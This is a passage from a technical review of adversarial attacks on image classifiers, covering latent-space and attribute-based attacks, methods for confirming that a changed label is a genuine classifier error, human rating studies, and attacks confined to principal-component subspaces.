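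A shared vector can do much better if the attacker optimises the whole vector for the purpose. Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, did this with faces from CelebA labelled as smiling or not smiling. Their scenario has a sender and a receiver, like that of Kos and colleagues, but the attacker alters the 200-number code instead of the picture. The attacker learns a single vector $\Delta z$, adds it to the code to switch the label one way, and subtracts it to switch the label the other way. Training minimises

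$$\text{BCE}(1-y, \tilde{y}) + \|\Delta z\|_p,$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is a classifier's output for the decoded face and BCE is cross-entropy for two classes. The first term rewards the opposite label and the second keeps the vector small. With $p = 1$ the vector has fewer large entries than with $p = 2$, though this did not clearly improve the attack.

When the attack used the $\ell_2$ penalty and a VAE that the attacker had not interfered with, faces changed to "smile" got an average confidence of 0.98 for that label, and faces changed to "no smile" got 0.95. These scores came from a different classifier than the one used to learn $\Delta z$. Unaltered reconstructions scored only 0.79 and 0.85 for their correct labels, so by this measure the attacked faces were more typical of their new class than real members of it. Creswell and colleagues point out that such high confidence could give the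 attack away. They got similar confidence when they learned the vector while the VAE was still in training.

The attack is meant to make the face visibly smile or stop smiling, so the classifier is usually right about the new image, and the victim is the receiver who gets the wrong picture. These images are therefore not adversarial examples in this report's sense. A single vector worked well on faces and poorly on digits because the vector for faces could change the feature that defines the label, while the one for digits had to keep the class unchanged.

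Creswell and colleagues attribute their success to a "near-linear" latent space. VAEs can often turn one face smoothly into another as the code moves along a straight line between them. If the line from a neutral face to a smiling one has roughly the same direction for everyone, adding one vector will make most faces smile. But smooth interpolation does not guarantee a shared direction, because each pair of faces could have its own. The good results with one vector are better evidence, but the vector only has to push most faces far enough towards the other label, which can happen even if the path is far from linear.

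They also tried a multiplicative change, $z(1+\Delta z)$, which worked less well. It adds $z_j\,\Delta z_j$ to each coordinate, so it barely moves coordinates close to zero. To switch the label in both directions, it has to reverse the sign of coordinates that are positive for one class and negative for the other, but the VAE isn't trained to arrange them that way. In preliminary tests, it often increased the smile on faces that the classifier had already labeled as smiling.

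### Named attributes

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker change only named attributes of a given photograph. It uses two kinds of generative model that take attribute values as a separate input. In a Fader Network, the encoder learns to remove the attribute from the code, so the decoder must use the value it is given. An attribute GAN (AttGAN) leaves the attribute in the code and trains the generator to produce images that a classifier labels with the requested attributes. With either model, the attack passes the gradient of the loss back through the generator and updates only the attribute values.

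The attack targeted a classifier that distinguishes male from female faces with 99.7% accuracy on CelebA. The table shows its accuracy on 500 test images after this attack and after a cruder one that tries ten random settings and keeps the worst.

| Generator | Attributes the attack could change | After the attack | After random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
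| | Age | 35% | 96% |
| | Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| | Eyeglasses, age, smile | 3% | 87% |
| Three Fader Networks in sequence | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18% | 55.6% |
| | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 93% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

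Attacks using a single Fader Network were much more effective when they changed three attributes instead of one. (A sentence in the paper says the opposite, which must be a mistake.) The same was true against an age classifier, whose accuracy fell to 48–70% with one attribute and 7–28% with three.

The other rows are less clear. Nose shape alone reduced accuracy to 14%, but a sequence of networks that could also change eyeglasses and age reduced it only to 18%. An ideal search would use the extra attributes only where they helped. With AttGAN and five attributes, ten random guesses reduced accuracy far more than the optimised attack did, which means the optimiser missed many settings that fool the classifier. The drop in accuracy from 70.4% to 39.4% with a sixth attribute may therefore come from an easier optimisation problem. Random search did slightly worse with six attributes than with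 five.

Some attribute values were also extreme. CelebA records an attribute as present or absent, but the attack could set values from −3 to 3 in a Fader Network. A face edited this way may no longer have the same correct label, especially if the attribute is a moustache.

Joshi and colleagues compared their attack with pixel attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.74, the largest change that their own attack made to any pixel value. The pixel attack PGD left the classifier with 26.2% accuracy, while the best attribute attack left it with 1%. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, according to the supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, so a budget of 1.74 is 87% of the full range. That is enough to replace most of the picture, so PGD probably did poorly because of its settings. Another pixel attack reduced accuracy to zero.

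### What the bound on attributes proves

Joshi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about the number of attributes, $k$, using a much simpler attack. The inputs come from two normal distributions with means $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier is linear, with a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1. The attacker may add any combination of $k$ fixed perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $U$, as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The probability $\beta$ that the attacker can cause an error then satisfies

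$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{\big(\hat{w} \cdot \theta^\star - k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|\hat{w}^\top U\|_\infty\,\varepsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The term $\hat{w} \cdot \theta^\star$ is the average score of an input from the positive class. The subtracted amount caps how far the attack can lower the score. It depends on how strongly the classifier responds to the available directions ($\|\hat{w}^\top U\|_\infty$) and on a norm of $U$ that comes from converting the pixel budget into a limit on the attack's coefficients. The bound applies only when the subtracted amount does not exceed the average score.

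Suppose $\sigma = 1$, the average score is 4, and each extra direction raises the ceiling by 1. The bound is then 0.03% with no attack and 13.5% with two directions. With four, it reaches 100% and is uninformative.

This bound guarantees the defender a maximum error rate, and the guarantee weakens as $k$ grows. It does not prove that attacks get stronger, because the true error rate may be well below the bound. It also does not cover deep classifiers or the nonlinear generators in the face experiments. The supplement states the theorem with $\sqrt{k}$ but derives it with $k$, so the correct rate is unclear.

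More direct evidence comes from an experiment with a small neural network and artificial digits of 100 pixels. Accuracy fell as $k$, the number of directions available to the attacker, increased. Additive changes did more damage than multiplicative ones at every $k$, as in LatentPoison. Passing the result through a simple nonlinearity weakened both kinds of change, which the researchers call surprising and do not explain.

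### Using the attribute as a starting point

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measured what an attacker gains by following an attribute less strictly. The attack targeted face-verification networks, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, and tried to make one person's face match a specific other person's. An image editor first adds or removes an attribute, such as eyeglasses, and the attack then searches between the original and edited images for one that fools the network.

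When a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controlled how much of the edit to apply, the attack succeeded 0.08% of the time against one network and at most 0.31% against the others. Blending the two versions inside the editor instead, with a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every entry of a feature map, raised the success rate against the first network to 100% at the same threshold and with the same attributes.

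Matching a chosen person is much harder than switching a label between male and female, so the 0.08% doesn't contradict Joshi and colleagues' results. The extra weights make the attack more successful but harder to interpret. The finished image may still look like a face with glasses, but "added glasses" no longer explains why the network failed, because the attack depends on a detailed pattern of weights. Applying the same edit evenly would almost never work. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights makes the pattern smoother but doesn't make it correspond to an attribute we can name.

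The same problem affects comparisons between attributes. At a stricter threshold, edits to the mouth or eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while pale skin and eyeglasses remained more effective. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the networks are more robust to changes in local shape than in colour. But blending can only change features that differ between the original and the edited image. Editing the whole skin gives the attacker many more features to change than editing the mouth does, which could also explain the ranking.

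The extra freedom made the attack practical. Images prepared on the researchers' own network succeeded against Face++, a commercial face-verification service, 67.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack.

### Attributes and text in diffusion models

Attacks on images have since moved to diffusion models, and most still use attributes in this looser way. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods. One adjusts the latent code or the diffusion model itself until the classifier fails, and the other replaces selected parts of the code with those of another image. The paper reports success rates of about 100% in several settings. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a later attack by Dai and colleagues optimises several attributes together in the model's "h-space", the innermost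 layer of the network that removes the noise.

Text can replace a fixed list of attributes. *TRAP* (2025) describes a method by Liu and colleagues in which a free-text instruction guides denoising so that the adversarial image fits the description. An attacker can then ask for a change that no dataset has labelled. But an instruction such as "make the hair red" doesn't define a line through latent space, so there is no crossing distance to report. The search usually adjusts other variables too. The baselines in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) include AdvDiff and VENOM, which alter the latent code during denoising, and SD-NAE, which carries gradients back through all the denoising steps. Many pictures fit the same instruction, and the optimiser picks one that fools the classifier.

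Recent work treats the restriction to one attribute mainly as a drawback. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for optimising a single semantic factor, but adds that the more flexible latent attacks often fail to preserve the original image's content. In 2026, Shaar and colleagues dropped named attributes and relied on the decoder to keep the changes smooth. That is reasonable if the only goal is to fool a classifier. Changing a single coordinate or attribute is still useful for finding out which visible change the classifier responds to, provided that the generator changes only the named feature.

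## When a changed label is a mistake by the classifier

When an attack changes the classifier's label, the new label is a mistake only if it is wrong for the new image. A latent attack can change the whole image, so the experimenter has to show that the new image still belongs to the original class.

### The argument

For an image $x$ and a generated image $x' = G(z')$, the argument runs:

1. $x$ belongs to class $y$.
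2. $x'$ still belongs to class $y$.
3. The classifier gives $x'$ another label.
4. Therefore the classifier is wrong about $x'$.

Concluding that the classifier made a mistake requires knowing only the true class of $x'$ and the class the classifier assigns to it. The class of $x$ is evidence for the true class of $x'$, and that evidence gets weaker the more the attack changes the image. The dataset provides the label of $x$, and running the classifier gives its prediction for $x'$, but there is no comparable way to establish what $x'$ actually shows.

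Song and colleagues define the correct label through an oracle $o$, which stands for human judgement and covers only images that look realistic to people. Any such image with $o(x) \ne f(x)$ is an adversarial example, whether or not it started from a real one. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires an original image with exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. People must most often choose the same label for the original and the changed image $x'$, the classifier must get $x'$ wrong, and people must find $x'$ about as free of visible editing as real images. The conditions on the original prevent an attacker from counting as successes images that the classifier already mislabelled, or photographs of two objects where the classifier merely switches from one valid label to another.

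Fazlija and colleagues' definition uses the most common human label, even when people are almost evenly split. If 51% of people read a digit as a 4 and 49% read it as a 9, the digit counts as a 4, and a classifier that answers 9 counts as fooled.

### Smiles, hair and a digit between 4 and 9

If an attacker moves a face's latent code along a direction that adds a smile, a smile classifier should switch from "not smiling" to "smiling". Keeping the old label would be a mistake, because the face now smiles. The classifier in LatentPoison was usually right in such cases.

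If a latent direction changes only hair colour, a switch in the classifier's smile label is a mistake. But a "blond" direction may also lift the corners of the mouth if blond people smile more often in the training photographs. The experimenter therefore has to ask people whether the new face is smiling, rather than rely on the direction's name.

A digit moved halfway from 4 to 9 may have no settled label. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) searched a VAE's latent space for the nearest code at which a digit classifier changes its answer. One resulting image looks like a digit, but they say it isn't clear whether it is a 4 or a 9. Neither answer would be a mistake for that image, but 2 would be.

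A traversal from a 4 to a 9 can still reveal mistakes if people label the images along it. Suppose most people see a 4 until 60% of the way and a 9 afterwards, while the classifier switches at 30%. The classifier is then wrong about the images in between, though the mistake is clear near 30% and doubtful near 60%. Comparing the two switching points shows how far the classifier's boundary is from the human one, which a count of changed labels can't show. The same comparison works for a smile that appears gradually.

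### Asking the generator for the right class

A class-conditional generator should draw a 4 when asked for a 4, whatever the code. Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to trust it over the classifier. Take a random linear function with $m$ inputs, $n$ outputs and independent weights of size at most $K$, and change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. With probability $1-\delta$, the average change per output is at most

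$$\varepsilon K m + 4\varepsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\log 2 + \log(1/\delta))}{n}}.$$

The limit is lower for functions with few inputs and many outputs. A generator is such a function, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. The researchers therefore argue that when the two disagree about the class, the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

They call the assumptions strong. An upper limit also doesn't show how much either function actually changes, and the weights of a trained network aren't independent. A small average change in the pixels can still change the class, since a short stroke can turn a 4 into a 9.

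The search also selects for the generator's errors, because it looks for any disagreement between the intended class and the classifier's label, whichever model caused it. Suppose that a generator draws the wrong class for 2% of codes and that a classifier mislabels 1% of the images in which the class is right. If the classifier labels the wrongly drawn images correctly, the generator causes about two-thirds of the disagreements.

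Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured how often a changed label is the classifier's mistake. They ran the same genetic algorithm on the latent codes of VAEs, conditional GANs and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, and stopped at the first image that the classifier did not assign to the intended class. The GANs received the intended class as an input and the diffusion model received it in a text prompt, while the VAEs started from the code of a real image. Two of the 364 participants then examined each image and chose the class it showed or marked it as invalid, for example because it was not a handwritten digit.

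For each generator, the table shows the number of images that the classifier mislabelled, the number of those images that people judged valid, and the number of those valid images that still showed the intended class. The counts are for the larger of two starting step sizes.

| Task | VAE | Conditional GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
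| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Added up, only 363 of the 1,104 changed labels, or 33%, were confirmed mistakes by the classifier. Starting with steps a tenth of the size raised the share only to 38%, although the algorithm could enlarge its steps when it got stuck. The published percentages for label preservation look better because they leave out invalid images. For the VAE on MNIST, 49% of the valid images kept their class, but only 36% of all the mislabelled ones did. (The totals are somewhat pessimistic, since images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity don't count as valid.)

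Song and colleagues' conditional GAN did far better on MNIST, where raters confirmed 85% or more of the images. The gap may be due to the two studies' different GANs, classifiers and rating rules. It may also be due to stopping at the first changed label, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where ambiguous digits are likely.

A VAE without a class input can fail to preserve an image's class even before any attack begins. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) reports that several very small VAEs reconstructed an unusual 7 as a 3, a 9 or a 4. Larger latent codes mostly solved this for digits. On small ImageNet photographs in ten classes, a classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4% on the originals to 59.5% on reconstructions from a complex VAE and 32.6% on those from a simple one.

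### Limiting the pixel distance

Another safeguard is to reject any generated image whose pixels differ too much from the original's. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists pixel distance and manual inspection among the ways researchers check generated test inputs.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to class when changes are large. Suppose closing the top of a 4 turns 8 pixels from black to white. The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, and the digit is now a 9. Shifting a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide by a single column changes 40 pixels, a distance of about 6.3, but doesn't change the digit. Any limit that allows the shift also allows the change of class. A limit strict enough to exclude both would keep the original label correct, but would also exclude most of the changes that make latent attacks worth studying.

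### Using a second classifier as judge

A second classifier can check thousands of images with little effort, but it misses mistakes that it shares with the first. It is also less reliable as a check if the search for adversarial images used it, because the search then also favours images that it gets wrong. Song and colleagues gave their auxiliary classifier a weight of zero in all their MNIST attacks, so it can't explain how well those digits kept their class. They used it for house numbers and faces but did not report a comparison without it.

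Their transfer experiment gives a rough idea of how well an independent classifier would judge these images. They took MNIST images that had fooled one adversarially trained network, kept those that a majority of raters accepted, and tested five other networks on them. Three agreed with the raters on 93% to 95% of the images, and the two certified classifiers agreed on 77% and 84%. For images with added pixel noise, agreement was 63% to 85%. A single judge would therefore have rejected 5% to 37% of the genuine adversarial examples. The experiment can't show how many bad images a judge would accept, because the raters had already removed them.

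### Asking people

Human raters are the best check on whether a changed label is the classifier's mistake, but the result depends on what they are asked and how their answers are combined. Song and colleagues had five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label each image and took the majority vote. Workers saw ten images at a time, with a button for each class and another for images that were not legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the dataset's labels.

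Every image in the tests of certified defences had already fooled the classifier, so the success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% measure how often the images kept their true label. When attacks on adversarially trained networks aimed for a wrong label chosen in advance, the success rates were 85.2% for MNIST, 84.2% for house numbers and 91.1% for faces.

The raters agreed on these images much less than readers might infer from the 99.6%. All five chose the same label for about 55% of the faces, and Song and colleagues put the share at 40–50% or more across the datasets. A majority vote can confirm the intended class even when an image is ambiguous. If each rater has an even chance of choosing the intended class or one other, the majority will choose the intended class half the time. If each rater chooses it with a probability of 60%, the majority will choose it 68% of the time. Some of the confirmed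 successes are therefore probably images without a clear label. Reporting the share of images with at least four matching votes would show how much the result depends on them.

Raters also need to know the classes. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because untrained workers find clothing and CIFAR-10 labels harder. Even with faces, the vote can only establish whether people see a face as male or female, because a generated face does not belong to a real person whose sex could be checked.

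### Images that confuse people too

Kang and colleagues deliberately measured ambiguity. Starting from 100 handwritten digits and 100 letters, they searched a VAE's latent space for images on a classifier's decision boundary, and used two pixel attacks, FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's, to make images on the boundary between the same two classes. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled each class, from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

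$$5 - |\text{rating for the new class} - \text{rating for the original class}|,$$

so a clear 7 rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" scores 1, and an image rated 3 for both scores 5.

Each latent image was compared with its original and the two pixel-attack images made from that original. The latent image was the most confusing of the four for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters, compared with 25% expected by chance. The differences from FGSM were modest. A randomly chosen latent digit scored higher than a randomly chosen FGSM digit about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

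Kang and colleagues consider this a success because their tool is meant to find such boundary cases. They reason that if a search stays among realistic images and the classifier is good on such images, the search can confuse the classifier only by making an image that really is confusing. The same reasoning undermines many claims of successful latent attacks, since a classifier that is unsure where people are unsure has made no mistake. The modest differences suggest that the reasoning holds only in part. The raters also scored resemblance without choosing a class, so the study gives no count of images that kept their label.

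Kang and colleagues also added the two ratings together to check that the images weren't meaningless. The sum averaged 6.12 for the latent digits and 6.24 for real ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Images that resemble neither class would score about 2, so there can't have been many of them. The sum doesn't show whether the digits were clear, because a clear 7 (5 + 1) and a blur halfway between 7 and 9 (3 + 3) both score 6.

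### Realism is a separate question

An image can keep its class and still look artificial, like a lizard with unnatural red patches. When Song and colleagues showed raters a latent adversarial digit next to a real one, the raters picked it out as artificial 76.8% of the time for one certified defence and 78.2% for the other. They picked out digits from pixel attacks with similar success rates more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

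Recent human studies often measure only realism. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate images from six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The three diffusion-based attacks averaged −1.39 (DiffAttack), −1.16 (ACA) and −0.52 (AdvPP), while real images in the same tests averaged between 0.59 and 1.00. All three differed from the real images by far more than the permitted 0.2. The raters did not name the object in the picture, so the study does not show how many images met its own condition that the class stay unchanged. In a 2026 study by Shaar and colleagues, raters also judged only whether images were modified.

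Automatic scores can't replace human ratings. The colour attack that people found most obviously altered came first in a combined ranking on eight standard image-quality measures, and no per-image measure consistently tracked the human ratings. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) report in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that people rated their diffusion-made test images up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier methods, but this figure doesn't measure how often the images kept their labels.

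### Sparsely covered regions of latent space

Unrealistic images often come from codes unlike those of any training data, either far from the origin or in a gap between clusters of ordinary codes.

Maryam and colleagues kept each coordinate within the range observed for their generator. This is weaker protection than it seems, because coordinates that are each within their normal range can form a combination that practically never occurs. Suppose a code has 100 coordinates, each between −3 and 3. A code with every coordinate at its limit is 30 units from the origin, whereas nearly all codes drawn from a standard normal distribution are about 10 units away.

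Keeping codes nearer the centre, known as truncation, seems to help. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST test images (44%) made without truncation and 80% of those made with moderate truncation. For CIFAR-10, the share accepted was also highest with moderate truncation and fell slightly with tighter truncation. With so few images, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

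An error in an empty region is weak evidence of how the classifier will do in ordinary use. If codes from some region come up once in a million draws, getting every one of them wrong lowers accuracy on randomly generated images by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The error matters more for security, because an attacker can submit an image that would almost never turn up by chance. Even then, it is a mistake only if people can tell what the image shows.

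## Attacks confined to principal components

The quality of a latent attack depends on its generator. Principal components are a simpler way to restrict an attack to directions in which real images vary. The attacker computes the components from a dataset, chooses some of them, and adds only combinations of those to the image. No network has to reconstruct the image, so there is no inversion error, and a limit on the pixel change preserves the correct label as reliably as in an ordinary pixel attack. However, a component adds the same pattern of light and dark to every image, regardless of where a digit's strokes are.

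### How the attack works

Let the columns of $U_q$ be $q$ chosen eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The attack looks for the list of $q$ numbers $\Delta z$ that maximises the loss on

$$x' = x + U_q\,\Delta z, \qquad \|\Delta z\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

Each entry of $\Delta z$ is the amount of one component to add. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) computes a separate covariance matrix for each class and attacks an image with the components of its own class. This makes sense because the components of a single class describe only how its members differ from one another, while part of the variance in a whole dataset comes from differences between classes, such as ships and frogs.

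Ordinary PGD works on $\Delta z$ with almost no modification. The columns of $U_q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the change in the image, $U_q\,\Delta z$, has the same length as $\Delta z$. The gradient with respect to $\Delta z$ is $U_q^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. If a step makes $\Delta z$ longer than $\varepsilon$, the projection scales it back to length $\varepsilon$. There is no generator to stretch some directions more than others, so $\varepsilon$ sets the same limit on the length of the pixel change for every image.

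This shortcut depends on the $\ell_2$ norm. Suppose the only allowed direction in a two-pixel image is (2, 1), the current change is (0.4, 0.2), and no pixel may change by more than 0.3. Clipping gives (0.3, 0.2), which no longer points along (2, 1). The nearest change along (2, 1) is (0.32, 0.16), which breaks the limit again. PGD would have to solve a separate optimisation problem after every step to find the nearest change that meets both conditions. Clipping the finished image to the valid brightness range causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

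With all $d$ components, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $U_d$ only rotates the coordinates. Every change $\delta$ equals $U_d\,\Delta z$ for $\Delta z = U_d^\top\delta$, which has the same length as $\delta$, so the attack is an ordinary $\ell_2$ attack. With fewer components, the attacker chooses from a subset of the same changes, so a perfect search can never do better than it would with all the components at the same budget.

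The top components, those with the largest eigenvalues, stand in for the data manifold. Xiao and colleagues justify this as a first-order approximation, which replaces a curved surface with a flat one. But it is cruder than a true first-order approximation, because a curved surface has a different flat approximation at each point, while the attack uses the same components for every image in a class. The bottom components, along which the data hardly vary, stand in for directions that leave the manifold. In both cases, the attack changes the image only along the chosen components and leaves its values along the others as they were.

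Whether top or bottom components are more useful to an attacker depends on the classifier. In the earlier two-pixel example, the top component brightens both pixels together, and the bottom component brightens one pixel while darkening the other. If a classifier compares the two pixels using the score $x_1 - x_2$, changes along the top component don't affect the score, but a change of length 1.41 along the bottom component can bring the image (1, −1) to the boundary. If the classifier uses the sum $x_1 + x_2$ instead, only changes along the top component affect the score. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so an attacker can't use them to predict which attack will succeed.

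### Top against bottom components on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues compared attacks along the first and last principal components of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. They attacked a Wide-ResNet-28, a convolutional network. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy fell to 12% under an attack along the first 500 components, to 22% under one along the last 500, and to 5.27% under one that used all 3,072.

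Attacks confined to the top components caused more errors than those confined to the bottom components, which counts against the idea that classifiers fail only when an attack leaves the manifold. But the bottom-component attacks also made this network mislabel most images, so it was vulnerable in both kinds of direction. The difference is one of degree, and it is evidence about the manifold only to the extent that the top components approximate it.

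The results for a network with adversarial training are less clear because the paper contradicts itself. With 1,000 components, accuracy was 58.74% under one attack and 66.43% under the other. The text assigns the lower accuracy to the bottom components, which would make them more damaging, but the passage's heading and conclusion both state that attacks confined to the top components succeed more often. The sentence with the numbers mentions the top components first, then reverses the order when it assigns the results. The most likely explanation is a wording error, in which case 58.74% belongs to the top components.

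The text also gives this network an accuracy of 73.22% against PGD with all components, which doesn't fit either reading because it is higher than both restricted results. If the budgets were equal, the full attack would have missed many changes that the restricted attacks found. It is more likely that the budgets differed or one of the figures is wrong. The paper gives a budget of 0.5 for adversarial training but none for the component attacks. (If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 0.009.) The accuracies on unattacked images also look reversed, at 95.71% with adversarial training and 92.14% without. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy, as it did in the paper's CIFAR-100 experiments.

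The computer-science bibliography dblp lists a later journal version in *Pattern Recognition*, volume 159 (2025). The figures for the adversarially trained network are worth checking against that version, because the 2022 text supports a difference of about 8 percentage points between the two attacks but does not reliably show which was stronger.

Xiao and colleagues report similar results on CIFAR-100, but components computed separately for each class are a doubtful approximation of the manifold there. Each class has only 500 training images, which can vary in at most 499 independent directions around their mean. If the components were computed one class at a time, as the definition says, at least 2,573 of the 3,072 components have zero variance, and their order is arbitrary. The "first 1,000 components" would then include at least 501 along which the training images of that class do not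 vary.

The researchers also trained networks on these restricted adversarial examples. They report that training with changes along the top 100 components gave 96.17% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, which was better than ordinary training. Training with changes along the bottom components didn't produce this improvement. They conclude that restricted training doesn't make a network more robust to a full attack on CIFAR-10. This can't be true for every number of components, since training with all 3,072 is ordinary adversarial training, which does improve robustness.

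On CIFAR-100, training with the last 3,000 components gave a robust accuracy of 42.89%. This is close to the 43.92% that the main text reports for ordinary adversarial training, as expected when the attack can use 98% of the components. The appendix compares it with 24.60% instead, which makes restricted training look far better than it probably is.

### How much the number of components explains

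A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. Giving an attacker a larger subspace helps even if the directions are random, so a fair judgement of the top components needs a baseline for size alone. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, provide one. They ran PGD attacks in random subspaces $V$ of the space $X$ of all images and found that success depends on the budget and the number of dimensions only through the combination

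$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{r}=1,$$

where $p$ identifies the norm that limits the change. For an $\ell_2$ budget, $r = 2$, so the effective budget shrinks with the square root of the share of dimensions. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $r = 1$, and it shrinks in direct proportion to that share.

The rule follows from a linear classifier with the score $w \cdot x + b$. Suppose the attacker may change only $m$ of the $n$ pixel values. By Hölder's inequality, the most that a change with $\ell_p$ norm $\varepsilon$ can alter the score is

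$$\varepsilon\Big(\sum_{i \in S} |w_i|^r\Big)^{1/r},$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed pixel values. The label can flip only if this is at least as large as the distance of the score from zero. When the attacker gets a random set of $m$ values, the sum contains on average a share $m/n$ of the total over all $n$. Taking the root turns this into a factor of $(m/n)^{1/r}$, so the attack is about as strong as an unrestricted one with its budget multiplied by that factor.

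If a score is a weighted sum of 100 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.1, an attacker who can change all of them under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ can alter the score by up to $10\varepsilon$. An attacker who can change only 25 can alter it by up to $2.5\varepsilon$, and so needs four times the budget to have the same effect. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the two figures are $\varepsilon$ and $0.5\varepsilon$, so the second attacker needs only twice the budget.

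Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For ImageNet they attacked 10,000 images and drew a new random subspace for each. They plotted the success rate against $\varepsilon$ for subspaces of different sizes, and the curves became almost identical when they rescaled $\varepsilon$ by the formula. Success fell substantially only when the attacker could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. The rule was derived for linear classifiers, so the fact that it also fits deep networks supports Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples result from roughly linear behaviour in many dimensions.

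The formula fails for the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. There $1/r$ is zero, so the formula predicts that the size of the subspace makes no difference. But for a linear classifier, the best $\ell_1$ attack changes only the pixel with the largest weight, and a small random subset of pixels will probably not contain that pixel.

For Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the $\ell_2$ rule gives a factor of $\sqrt{500/3072}$, or about 0.40, so an attack along 500 random directions should do about as well as a full attack with 40% of the budget. The first 500 components are special only if attacks along them do better than this, and the experiment included neither 500 random directions nor a full attack with a smaller budget. The number of components can't explain the gap between 12% and 22%, because both sets had 500. It could explain much of the overall damage,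 since 500 components are 16% of the total, well above the level at which Godfrey and colleagues saw success fall off (although on a different dataset).

For a linear classifier, the strength of any $\ell_2$ attack in a subspace depends on

$$\rho = \frac{\|U_q^\top w\|_2}{\|w\|_2},$$

the fraction of the weight vector's length that lies in the subspace. The restriction multiplies the budget by $\rho$, which is about $\sqrt{q/d}$ for random directions. In a deep network, the gradient at the current image plays the part of $w$. Measuring $\rho$ for the top and bottom components would therefore be a cheap first check on which of them the classifier responds to.

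It would also show why separate tests of the top and bottom components can miss vulnerable images. Suppose that a subspace and its complement each contain half of the squared length of $w$, so that $\rho$ is 0.71 for both. If an unrestricted attack needs 90% of the budget to move an image to the boundary, the image withstands an attack confined to either subspace but not one that can use both. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* similarly proves that the risk from unrestricted attacks can be above zero even when the risks from changes within the manifold and from changes perpendicular to it are both zero.

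### Components of the data and components of the gradients

Some attacks use principal components of gradients. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) attacks classifiers that return only a label. Like HSJA, it estimates the gradient at the decision boundary from the labels of randomly changed images, but it needs fewer queries because it draws the changes from a small subspace. In one version, the researchers compute the gradients of five other networks on 280,000 images, average them across the networks for each image, and apply PCA to the results. They use the top 9,408 of 150,528 components as the subspace.

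These components describe how the gradients vary from image to image, whereas components of the data describe how the images vary. The two can be completely different. In the two-pixel example with the score $x_1 - x_2$, the gradient is always (1, −1), so an analysis of the gradients would find only that direction, which is the bottom component of the data. An attack along the top gradient components is designed to find what the classifier responds to, so its success doesn't show whether the changes stay near the manifold.

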